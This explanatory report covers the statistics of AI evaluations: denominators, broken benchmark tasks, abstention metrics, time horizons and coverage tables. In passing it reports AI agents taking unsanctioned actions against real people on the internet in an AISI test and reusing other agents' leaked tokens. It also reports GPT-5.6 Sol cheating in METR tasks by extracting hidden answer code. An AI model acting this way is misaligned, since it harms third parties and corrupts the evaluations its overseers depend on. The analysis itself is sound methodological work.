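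A success rate calculated across all completed runs gives more weight to tasks with more completed runs. If all six runs on an easy task succeed, while only two runs on a hard task finish and both fail, the success rate is 6/8, or 75%. Averaging the two tasks' success rates gives 50%, which is the better figure if the two tasks matter equally.

Running each task only once is cheaper but gives a noisier score. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on a widely used programming benchmark. Scores based on a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run, so a lead of two or three points may be noise.

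A count of actions differs from a count of runs because one run can contain several actions. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity evaluation 122 times across seven models. In 10 of the runs, an AI agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August. AISI counted 19 such actions, most of them from one sustained line of activity by a single agent. The share of runs with at least one such action is 10/122, or 8.2%. Dividing 19 by 122 gives 15.6%, but that isn't a share of runs.

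The 8.2% also combines models that behaved very differently:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The 9 comes from subtraction, since these two models account for all 19 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions were in one run. If AISI had given every model the same number of runs, and each had misbehaved at its observed rate, the overall share would have been about 3.4%. If AISI had run only Mythos 5, it would have been 21%. Readers therefore need the number of runs per model to interpret the overall share.

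The zero in the last row is weak evidence about any one of the five models. If the 44 runs were split evenly, each model had about nine, and a model that misbehaves in 28% of its runs would still have about a 5% chance of showing no misbehavior in nine runs.

The runs also influenced one another. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and reused its accounts. OpenAI (2026) confirms that GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another lab's agent had left in public. A standard confidence interval would be too narrow here because it assumes independent runs.

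AISI had also misconfigured the prompt in some runs, so the agent wrongly treated the challenge as unsolvable within the intended scope. Those runs belong in the 122 because the actions happened, but a separate rate for the correctly configured runs would be useful. None of these rates applies to ordinary use, since AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

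### Faulty tasks

Bjarnason and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from real software projects. For each problem, the model gets a description and the project's code, and it passes if its changes satisfy a set of hidden tests. A correct solution can fail if a test requires something that the description doesn't mention.

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of 138 of the problems, with at least six software engineers reviewing each one. It found that 59.4% were flawed:

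| Fault | Share of the 138 | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Tests insist on one way of writing the solution | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check for features that the description leaves out | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

The 59% figure covers only the 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that OpenAI audited, of which it found 82 flawed. Those 82 are 16.4% of the full set of 500. OpenAI did not audit the other 362 problems, so without any assumption about them, the flawed share of the whole set lies between 16% and 89%.

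The true share is probably much nearer the bottom of that range. OpenAI chose the 138 problems because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. A test that rejects correct solutions can make a model keep failing, so this fault was most likely to appear among the problems chosen. The audit was also unlikely to find the opposite fault, tests lax enough to pass wrong solutions, because models would solve those problems easily.

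How much a model's score would change if the 82 flawed problems were removed depends on how many of them it had passed. The best score that OpenAI cites is 80.9%, or about 404 of 500. A model with that score would get 404/418, or 97%, on the remaining problems if it had passed none of the 82, and 373/418, or 89%, if it had passed 31. The second case is realistic, because GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. OpenAI took this as a sign that the model had seen material about them in training. An evaluator who removed the 82 problems from the denominator but left the 31 passes in the numerator would make the same mistake as the draft rules for the green asset ratio.

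OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter screened all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 for closer review. One review method found 200 broken tasks and another found 249. OpenAI gives these as shares of the whole set, 27.4% and 34.1%, which look much better than 59.4%. The comparison reverses once both audits use the same denominator:

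| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Broken, as a share of tasks reviewed closely | 59% | 70% or 87% |
| Broken, as a share of the whole set | At least 16% | At least 27% or 34% |

The second row is still an imperfect comparison because the Pro audit screened every task, which gave it more chances to find faults. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro.

Broken tasks can raise scores as well as lower them. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro was 80.3%, or about 587 of 731 tasks. If 249 tasks are broken, only 482 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. With the lower count of 200 broken tasks, it must have passed at least 56. Some of these passes may be undeserved, since the audit found tasks whose tests accept incomplete solutions.

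### Runs that fail for technical reasons

METR's roughly 1,000 runs for one model should take about a day, but METR often has to restart some because the infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing. If a server outage ends a run, the best remedy is to repeat it, because the outage isn't evidence about the AI system and repeating the run keeps the denominator the same. But a run should count as a failure if the agent itself filled the disk or deleted a file it needed.

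If a run ends because it reached a time or token limit, an evaluator can count it as a failure to finish within that limit, but shouldn't present it as proof that the system couldn't do the task. (A token is a short piece of text that a model reads or writes.) METR checks whether the model had a large enough token budget.

Sometimes the evaluator can't repeat runs that crashed. If 20 of 200 runs crash and 90 of the other 180 succeed, the published rate is 50%, and the rate for all 200 lies between 45% and 55%. Long tasks are more likely to crash, so if they are also harder, the 50% is probably too high.

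Evaluators also need to look for technical faults in successful runs, because a broken scoring program can pass a wrong answer. They naturally investigate surprising failures, and may run a task again after finding a broken server. If they check only failures, they will miss the errors that raised the system's score.

### Abstentions and the risk-coverage curve

An *abstention* is a test item that the system declines to answer. Two invented systems take a test of 100 questions:

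| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted | 40 | 95 |
| Right | 32 | 57 |
| Wrong | 8 | 38 |
| Accuracy over attempts | 80% | 60% |
| Accuracy over all questions | 32% | 57% |

A has the higher accuracy on attempted questions, and B has the higher accuracy on all questions. A's 80% accuracy on attempted questions helps someone who has received an answer from A decide whether to trust it, while its 32% accuracy on all questions helps someone decide whether A can handle the whole workload.

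A gave no answer to 60 questions. If the claim is about how often A gives a correct answer when it is allowed to abstain, no data are missing from the 32%. The 60 abstentions are missing results if the claim is about how many questions A would get right if it had to answer all of them, which could have been anywhere from 32 to 92.

A also picked its own 40 questions, and probably picked the ones it found easy. Researchers deal with this through *selective prediction*, the study of systems that can decline to answer. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to a 1970 paper by Chow, who worked out when a classifier should decline, given the costs of errors and rejections. The field uses two measures, which *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) defines as:

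coverage = (right + wrong) / all questions

risk = wrong / (right + wrong)

System A has 40% coverage and 20% risk, while System B has 95% coverage and 40% risk. A system that always abstains has zero coverage, and its risk is undefined.

To compare the two fairly, the evaluator needs a confidence score for each of B's answers. It accepts only the answers above a chosen level of confidence and treats the rest as abstentions. Lowering that level step by step raises the coverage and usually the risk:

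| Minimum confidence | Answers accepted from B | Wrong | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 | 6 | 40% | 15% |
| 0.7 | 70 | 21 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 95 | 38 | 95% | 40% |

The *risk-coverage curve* plots risk against coverage. At A's coverage of 40%, B's risk is 15% and A's is 20%, so B is the better system at that coverage even though its accuracy over attempts is lower. If 12 of B's 40 most confident answers had been wrong, a risk of 30%, A would have been better.

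*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) argues for this kind of matched comparison because the usual metrics describe a system only at the coverage it happens to have. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) summarises the curve by the area under it (lower is better) and by the risk at 80% and 90% coverage. The risk at a stated coverage is easier to apply, because the area includes coverage levels that a user may never want.

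Low coverage also leaves few answers for estimating accuracy. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) advises against interpreting risk from fewer than 50 accepted answers. A made only 40 attempts, and the 95% confidence interval around its 80% accuracy runs from about 65% to 90%.

Choosing between A and B as they stand requires a view on how much a wrong answer costs. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* uses the formula:

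utility = ((1 − τ) × right − τ × wrong) / all questions

Here τ (tau) is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when errors cost more. The utility is positive only if accuracy over attempts is above τ. At τ = 0.3, B scores 0.285 and A scores 0.20. At τ = 0.5, B scores 0.095 and A scores 0.12. They tie when τ is about 0.45. Someone who wants ideas to check later might therefore choose B, and someone who can't check the answers might choose A.

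### How one benchmark defines its rates

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, reports three rates that deal with abstentions differently. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The instructions tell each model to answer only if it is confident. A second AI model then grades every response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the version from October 2026, keeps the same three measures:

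| Measure | Formula | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | correct / all questions | 32% | 57% |
| Hallucination rate | incorrect / all responses that were not correct | 12% | 88% |
| Net score | 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions | 24 | 19 |

B didn't give the right answer to 43 questions, and on 38 of those it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining, so its hallucination rate is 88%. Readers could easily mistake that for the share of its answers that are wrong, which is 40%.

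This denominator shrinks as a system answers more questions correctly. If B correctly answered the five questions it now skips, it would have 62 right and 38 wrong. Its hallucination rate would rise to 100% even though it made no additional mistakes.

A system can also get a low rate by abstaining, whether or not it knows much. In September 2026 the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis's site was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. It had declined, or answered only partially, nearly every question it didn't get right. The highest accuracy at the time was 67%, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

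The net score combines right and wrong answers, and readers can sometimes recover both from the published figures. In the October version, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, so it answered about 22% of the whole set incorrectly. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which together imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Fable 5.1 gives more correct answers than Gemini 4 Carbon, but also more than four times as many wrong ones.

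A system that never answers gets a net score of 0, which Jackson and colleagues point out would have put it fourth among the 36 models they tested. None of those models came close to never answering, and the lowest attempt rate was 42%. Publishing the attempt rate next to the net score would let readers spot such a system immediately.

The October version also dropped "saturated" questions, which had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between models. Artificial Analysis explains that most models score lower as a result, even though they have not got worse. For instance, a model that answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly falls from 60% to 50% (40 out of 80) if the evaluator removes 20 questions that every model gets right.

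### Runs in which the system cheated

How a few runs are treated can matter a lot for METR's main measure, the *time horizon*. METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve that predicts an AI agent's chance of success from that time. The chance falls as tasks get longer, and the 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A 50% horizon of two hours means that METR expects the agent to succeed half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours, though the agent may need much less time.

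When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. METR counts a run as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Three ways of counting these runs give very different horizons:

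| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. It regards anything above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, which includes two of the three estimates and much of the interval around the 11.3-hour estimate. The middle interval extends to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

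Discarding the runs that involved cheating renormalises the result over the remaining runs, which as usual assumes that the missing results would resemble the rest. If every run on a task involved cheating, the whole task is dropped. This happened to several of the long tasks that would have helped most to estimate the time horizon, so the curve depended on shorter tasks.

Counting cheating runs as failures or as successes gives limits similar to the worst-case bounds for missing results. In an invented example with 10 runs, 3 succeed honestly, 3 fail honestly and 4 involve cheating. The success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator discards those runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success. If all 10 runs had been honest attempts, the rate would have been between 30% and 70%. These limits hold only if the evaluator has caught all the cheating, because undetected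 cheating is counted as honest success.

Counting cheating as failure makes sense if a reader wants to know how often the system completes a task within the rules. It works less well for measuring what the system could do, because a model that found a shortcut might also have been able to solve the task properly. METR was measuring capability, so the cheating runs left a gap in its data. It used other evidence, including benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, and concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks.

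METR also thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Two evaluators testing the same model on the same tasks could therefore lose different numbers of runs to cheating.

### Tasks without a human baseline

Calculating a time horizon also requires a *baseline* for every task, which is the time a human takes to complete it. For most tasks, METR pays skilled people to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. For the rest, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.

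In January 2026, METR (2026) reported that it had measured human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more (16%). In the previous version of the test, it had measured them for 6 of 14 such tasks (43%).

Coverage for the whole task set doesn't show how many of the long tasks lack measured human times. Most of METR's 228 tasks have measured times, but most of the long ones have only estimates. The horizons of the strongest models depend mainly on these long tasks, because the models solve nearly all the short ones. If experts would really need 25% less time for the long tasks than METR assumes, the true horizon of a model in that range would also be about 25% lower than reported, or 9 hours instead of 12.

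METR calculates its confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling the tasks and runs. This shows how much the result depends on which tasks and runs were selected, but the intervals don't account for human times that are too long or too short. When METR added the new tasks, the upper end of the interval for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

Dropping the tasks without measured times would be worse, because it would leave only five long tasks. A better check is to recalculate the horizon with higher and lower estimates of the human times and publish the range of results.

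Even the measured times exclude people who fail, since METR uses only successful attempts. Suppose two experts finish a task in 4 and 9 hours and a third gives up. The geometric mean of the two successful times is 6 hours. If the third would have finished in 20 hours, the mean for all three would be about 9. Leaving out failed attempts therefore makes both the task and the AI system's horizon look shorter. However, METR thinks its human times are probably too long overall, because the people it hires know less about a task's background than someone doing similar work in their own job.

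Revising the tasks can also change the results. For the January version, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, including new human times for 26. It generally removed or changed tasks because the description was confusing, the scoring had errors or a model could easily cheat. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while one version of GPT-4's fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. METR attributes such changes mainly to the new task set and to random variation between runs.

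METR revised its tests again in November 2026, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported new results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. The 5 of 31 figure therefore applies only to the January version. But measuring human times gets more expensive as tasks get longer, because someone has to spend days or weeks on each attempt.

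## Finding the gaps across AI developers and benchmarks

Even a perfectly counted evaluation gives one result for one system. Readers usually want to compare several systems on several evaluations, but nobody has published results for many of those combinations. A table with a row for each system and a column for each evaluation shows which results are missing.

As with any universe, the evaluator should fix the rows and columns by rule beforehand, because adding a column for every result it comes across would make the table look fuller than it should. It then marks each result F for first-party or T for third-party. Some cells will have both, and some will be empty. In this invented example, higher scores are better:

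| System | Coding | Refusing harmful requests | Avoiding bias | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | F 84, T 76 | T 60 | F 70 | 70 |
| B | F 78 | Empty | Empty | 78 |
| C | T 70 | T 50 | T 60 | 60 |
| D | F 74 | F 90 | Empty | 82 |

D has the highest average and B the second highest. But B's average is a single coding score, and A's developer reports a higher coding score for A. If B's two missing scores could each be anything from 0 to 100, its average over the three tests would be between 26 and 93. D's average includes a 90 for refusing harmful requests, which only D's developer has reported. Only A and C have results on all three tests, so only they can be compared in full, although A's bias score also comes from its developer.

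Nine of the 12 cells have a result, which gives 75% coverage. Third-party coverage is only 5 of 12, or 42%. A publisher should give both figures before any average.

### Which developers report responsible-AI benchmarks

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, has two tables of this kind for seven prominent models. One covers nine benchmarks of general capability, such as coding and mathematics. The other covers nine benchmarks of "responsible AI", which includes bias, security and factual accuracy. A tick means that the developer reported a result. Counting the ticks gives:

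| Model | Capability benchmarks | Responsible-AI benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| Gemini 3 | 8 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Mistral 3 Large | 3 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| All | 36 of 63 (57%) | 5 of 63 (8%) |

The five developer results cover at most five of the responsible-AI benchmarks, so at least four have no developer result. An "industry average" on any of the others would include very few models. Only GPT-5.2 has a result on StrongREJECT, a security benchmark, so the average there would be that one score.

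The 8% doesn't measure how much safety testing developers do. Stanford HAI notes that they also run internal evaluations and attack their own systems to find weaknesses, but rarely publish benchmark results that outsiders can compare. A developer that used a bias test other than the one listed would also get an empty cell. The tables also leave out third-party results, so outsiders may have tested a model whose column is empty. Third-party results need their own mark because, as Stanford HAI points out elsewhere in the report, independent testing doesn't always confirm developers' figures.

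### What an empty cell can mean

An empty cell can have at least three explanations. As with other missing results, only a test that doesn't apply leaves the denominator:

| Explanation | What the evaluator should do |
|---|---|
| Nobody ran the test | Run it if possible |
| Someone ran it and withheld the result | Ask for the result |
| The test doesn't apply to the system | Take the cell out of the denominator |

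The evaluator may also have overlooked a published result, so it should record where it searched and when.

Outsiders often can't tell the first two explanations apart. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, the study of social-impact reporting mentioned earlier, had a rule for documents in which a developer admitted not running an evaluation, but the researchers found none. Most empty cells should therefore be marked "unknown", which keeps them in the denominator and in the worst-case bounds.

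### How many results have a second source

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built a far larger table from public results. In June 2026 it covered 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, with about 102,000 results from 30 organisations. Most of the material came from a community repository that gathers results from evaluation software, leaderboards and volunteers. The researchers then matched different names for the same thing, such as "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4", and linked the results to descriptions of the benchmarks.

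The corpus contains 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark with at least one result. For 98.2% of those pairs, only one party reported results, so the corpus has no result from a second party that could confirm or contradict them.

The denominator of the 98.2% leaves out the empty cells. A table of 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks has about 3.7 million cells, and 49,865 is 1.4% of that. The 1.4% isn't a fair measure of coverage either, because nobody needs to run every old model on every new benchmark. A useful coverage figure would require a shorter list of models and benchmarks that matter for a particular decision.

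The single party is often not the developer. On MMLU-Pro, a widely used test of knowledge and reasoning, the corpus has results for 401 models:

| Who reported a result | Models |
|---|---|
| Third parties only | 383 |
| The developer only | 6 |
| Both | 12 |

Two or more organisations reported results for 166 of these models (41%), compared with 1.8% for the whole corpus, so second sources seem concentrated on a few popular benchmarks.

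Reuel and colleagues also found that results reported only by the developer were most common on benchmarks for AI agents (15.1%) and general benchmarks (12.5%), compared with 0.8% on safety benchmarks. A result counts toward these shares only if the developer published it, so the low share for safety could reflect how few safety results developers publish, consistent with the nearly empty table from Stanford HAI, rather than more independent testing.

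The corpus overrepresents English-language benchmarks and the largest models. It also misses results that never reached the repository, so a pair whose second result is missing looks as if it had only one source.

Name matching can have the same effect. In samples of 200 model names and 200 benchmark names, the matching was right for 98.3% of models but only 77.4% of benchmarks. If it splits one benchmark into two, two reports on the same test look like single reports on different tests. If it merges two benchmarks, reports on different tests can look like two reports on the same test that disagree.

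### Why disagreement is both 7.2% and 51.9%

When more than one party reported a result, Reuel and colleagues checked whether the scores differed by more than 5% of the metric's range, which is 5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. They give two rates of disagreement:

| | 7.2% | 51.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | A model and a benchmark | A model, a benchmark and a metric |
| Denominator | About 900 pairs with more than one party | 181 groups with scores from more than one organisation |
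| Disagreements | About 65 pairs | 94 groups |

The 900 and the 65 are calculated from the published percentages. One pair can include several metrics, such as accuracy on different parts of a benchmark, so about 65 pairs can contain 94 disagreements.

Two organisations can report on the same benchmark but publish different metrics, so their results can't be compared. Only 181 groups were comparable, so at most 181 of the 900 pairs could have shown a disagreement. The 7.2% disagreement rate is a share of all 900 pairs, which means it counts roughly 700 or more pairs as agreeing when they couldn't be compared. Among pairs with comparable scores, at least a third disagreed. The original green asset ratio had the same fault, because its denominator included many loans that could never count in the numerator.

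The 51.9% figure is the better measure of how often comparable scores differ, but it covers a very small part of the corpus. An accurate sentence would be "Of 181 cases in which several organisations published the same metric for the same model and benchmark, the scores differed by more than 5% of the scale in 94."

Scores can differ without anyone having made a mistake. Three organisations reported scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, ranging from 84.7% to 98.9%, probably because they set up the test differently. One organisation reported 20.9% for Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro and another reported 61.8%, but they may not have tested the same model, because Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes. The 5% rule also doesn't account for chance variation, which can easily exceed 5 points on a short test.

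Another comparison in the same study rests on even fewer cases, the 180 pairs (0.4% of the total) that had results from both the developer and a third party. Reuel and colleagues checked whether these results came with two settings needed to repeat the test, the temperature (how random the model's answers are) and the maximum answer length. Third parties supplied 16.6% of this information on average, and developers 0.0%.

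Matching the pairs is a good design because it compares the two groups on the same models and benchmarks. But developers choose which benchmarks to report, so the 180 pairs aren't a random sample. Evaluation software can also record settings automatically, while settings may be lost when a score is copied from a company's announcement into the repository.

Missing records also affect the study's documentation scores. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the expected information, or 3 of 28 fields. But only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching description in the database. Among the benchmarks reported for GPT-5, those with a description scored 93% and the others 11%. The low median is therefore mainly a result of missing descriptions in the database, and the benchmarks' creators may have documented them well elsewhere.

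### What developers report about social impacts

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* examined 186 reports that developers released with new models, along with other evaluations published later. The first version, from November 2025, had 183 of these later sources, and the 2026 conference version has 248, so a citation of the count is ambiguous unless it names the version.

Sixteen volunteers scored each report on seven topics:

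- 0 means that the report has no evaluation of the topic.
- 1 means a vague mention, such as "we check for bias".
- 2 means concrete results with little explanation of the method.
- 3 means enough detail to understand the evaluation properly.

Technical details that let a reader estimate energy use or financial costs also earned credit. Two people independently scored 390 items and gave the same score 85% of the time. The scores measure how much a developer disclosed, so a badly designed evaluation can still get a 3.

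| Topic | Reports that scored 0 | Share of the 186 |
|---|---|---|
| Working conditions of data labellers and moderators | 171 | 92% |
| Privacy | 154 | 83% |
| Bias and stereotypes | 125 | 67% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 121 | 65% |
| Environmental costs | 109 | 59% |
| Financial costs | 100 | 54% |
| Sensitive content | 93 | 50% |

Across the seven topics, 873 of 1,302 cells (67%) are empty. The unit is a report on a model release, so developers that release many models count more. OpenAI accounts for 17 of the 186 reports and xAI for 3.

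The study's headline comparison is an average score of 0.77 for developers and 2.64 for third parties. The developers' average includes a 0 for every topic that a release report left out, while the third-party average covers only evaluations that exist. For example, an outside researcher who published an excellent study of bias gets a 3, but adding a 0 for each of the six other topics would lower the researcher's average to 3/7, or 0.43.

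Excluding the 873 zeros raises the developers' average from 0.77 to about 1.8. Third parties, at 2.64, still give more detail when they report something, but more than half of the original gap comes from counting developers' omissions. The 0.77 is a reasonable measure if developers should cover all seven topics, but it isn't comparable with the 2.64.

Third parties can't fill every gap. The study found no third-party evaluations of labour conditions, which outsiders can't assess without information from the developer. They face a similar problem with energy use, since they may not know how much computing a model needed or where the data centre is.

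Reporting on some topics has also declined. The average score for environmental costs was 2.25 for the four models released in the third quarter of 2022 and 0.18 for the 11 released in the same quarter of 2025. Different developers released models in the two quarters, so this comparison alone can't show that any of them disclosed less. Comparisons within a company are more convincing. Meta, for example, reported on bias in detail for several early models but mentioned it only vaguely for its most recent one.

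The researchers interviewed ten people from commercial and non-profit developers in September 2025 to find out why. One said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us." Another said that the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies avoid looking bad by reporting nothing. Others mentioned a lack of staff and good methods. These accounts support both explanations for an empty cell. The company may have lacked the staff or methods to run the test, or it may have withheld the result to protect its image. Ten interviews can't establish how common each reason is, and smaller organisations and developers outside Europe and North America were poorly represented.

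### When two filled cells aren't equally informative

A mark in a cell shows that someone published a result, but readers may still not be able to interpret that result. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared three developers' reports with STREAM, a standard for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological risks. They chose reports from spring 2025 that were among the most detailed available, so their findings probably make the industry's reporting at that time look better than it was. The findings also don't show what developers report now.

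Of 23 criteria, at least one report met 16 at least partly, and no report met the other 7. The 16 of 23, or 70%, combines the best parts of all three reports. Individual tests did worse:

| Report and test | Criteria met at least partly | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3, laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 | 55% |
| OpenAI's o3, long questions on biological risks | 8 of 22 | 36% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, best result on any test | 11 of 23 | 48% |
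| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, best result on any test | 5 of 19 | 26% |

The denominators differ because Reed and colleagues marked some criteria "not applicable". For instance, a report on a test graded by computer doesn't need to describe human graders. They also gave a report credit for details the developer withheld, if the developer said the details were sensitive and an outside party had confirmed them. An evaluator could use a similar mark, "withheld but confirmed", for whole results.

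Results in the same column may also come from different versions of a test. All three developers used a form of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks a model to solve problems in laboratory work. OpenAI used an easier version with one correct answer per question, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%. When the test's creators asked for every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so a reader who saw only OpenAI's scores would miss the newer model's improvement.

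### Tests before and after safeguards

A single cell for "dangerous chemistry" can also obscure the difference between two kinds of test. Testing a model before adding safeguards measures what it could do if someone got around them, while testing it afterwards measures whether the safeguards work, for example whether the model refuses dangerous requests. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should publish both results.

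They illustrate the difference with four older models. Because they had no access to versions without safeguards, they used chemistry questions harmless enough for the models to answer. They then turned the questions into dangerous requests and recorded how often each model complied:

| Model | Correct answers on chemistry | Complied with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
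| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

Readers who saw only the first column would think GPT-4o and o1 were equally risky. If they saw only the second, they would think o1 was much like Gemini 1.5 Pro, even though o1 had considerably more chemistry knowledge and would be more useful to someone who bypassed its safeguards. The experiment is a demonstration and falls well short of a safety assessment, because multiple-choice questions only roughly measure the ability to help build a weapon.

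In July 2025, Bowen and colleagues found that most developers did not report test results both with and without safeguards. OpenAI had published both for o1. Anthropic had tested versions of its models that rarely refused, but had not published results with safeguards on. Google had published only results with safeguards on for Gemini 1.5, and DeepSeek had reported no safety evaluation for R1. If an evaluator had put Anthropic's and Google's results in one column, Anthropic's models could have looked more dangerous only because they were tested without safeguards.

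The table therefore needs a column for each condition. For example, UK AISI's figures for unsanctioned actions by AI agents belong in the "before" column because the developers' cyber filters were off. A developer with a result in only one of the two columns has 50% coverage.

### When the companies and indicators change

Such tables are also difficult to compare over time. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI developers on 100 indicators of how much they disclose about their models. Stanford HAI reports that the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025, and concludes that AI companies grew less transparent.

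The fall may be partly real, but the index itself also changed. The 2025 edition introduced new indicators and covered some companies for the first time, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Either change can lower the average without any company disclosing less:

| Invented change | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| Ten companies stay at 58 and three new ones score 15 | 58 | 48 |
| Every company loses 12 points because new indicators are harder | 58 | 46 |
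| Both, with the new companies' 15 already on the harder indicators | 58 | 39 |

The last row comes close to the published 40, although no company in this example has become more secretive. The numbers are invented, so the example doesn't show that this actually happened. To find out, a reader would need to compare only the companies and indicators that appear in both editions. New indicators may be worth adding because they cover something important, but their first scores are a starting point and can't show a decline.

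## Writing the coverage statement

A coverage statement gives the counts behind a percentage, so that readers can see which entities it describes and redo the calculation if they disagree with it. Eight entries are enough for most purposes. For the 20 AI developers, suppose the evaluator approached the 15 with the most users and 8 of them agreed to take part:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Universe | 20 companies that released a general-purpose AI model in the year to June |
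| Numerator | 6 developers that passed |
| Denominator | 8 developers that the evaluator examined |
| Coverage | 8 of 20 developers (40%), with 90% of users |
| Who chose | The evaluator chose 15 developers to approach, and each decided whether to take part |
| Reasons for missing results | No budget to approach 5, 4 refused, 3 did not reply |
| Treatment of missing results | The pass rate leaves them out |
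| Bounds | 30% to 90% of all 20 developers |

The numerator and denominator give the published 75%, and the other entries help a reader judge how far to trust it. Seven of the 12 missing developers refused or didn't reply, so their absence may be related to their safety practices. The other 5 are missing because they have few users and the budget ran out. A reader who is suspicious of the 7 but not of the 5 can assume a different pass rate for each group. If 1 of the 7 and 4 of the 5 would pass, the total is 11 of 20, or 55%.

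The evaluator should write "unknown" for anything it doesn't know. If it doesn't know the size of the universe, its headline should describe only the 8 developers.

### What belongs in the headline

The original headline was "75% of AI developers pass". With the template, it becomes: "Six of 20 AI developers passed our safety review, 2 failed, and 12 have no result." Readers can work out the coverage and the bounds from that sentence. In a results table, the same finding takes one row:

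| Review | Universe | Passed | Failed | No result | Coverage | Pass rate among examined | Range for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety practices | 20 | 6 | 2 | 12 | 40% | 75% | 30–90% |

The headline needs the result, the group it describes and the number of missing results, because people will quote it without the rest of the report. A note below can explain who chose the developers, why results are missing and how the evaluator treated them. The note should also give coverage by users, because the 75% isn't weighted by users.

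The missing results can go in the note if they couldn't make the headline false. If the evaluator had examined 19 of the 20 developers and 15 had passed, the share for all 20 would be 75% or 80%, so "most AI developers pass" would be true either way. With 6 passes among the 8 examined, the share for all 20 could be as low as 30%. "Most" might then be false, so the headline has to mention the gap.

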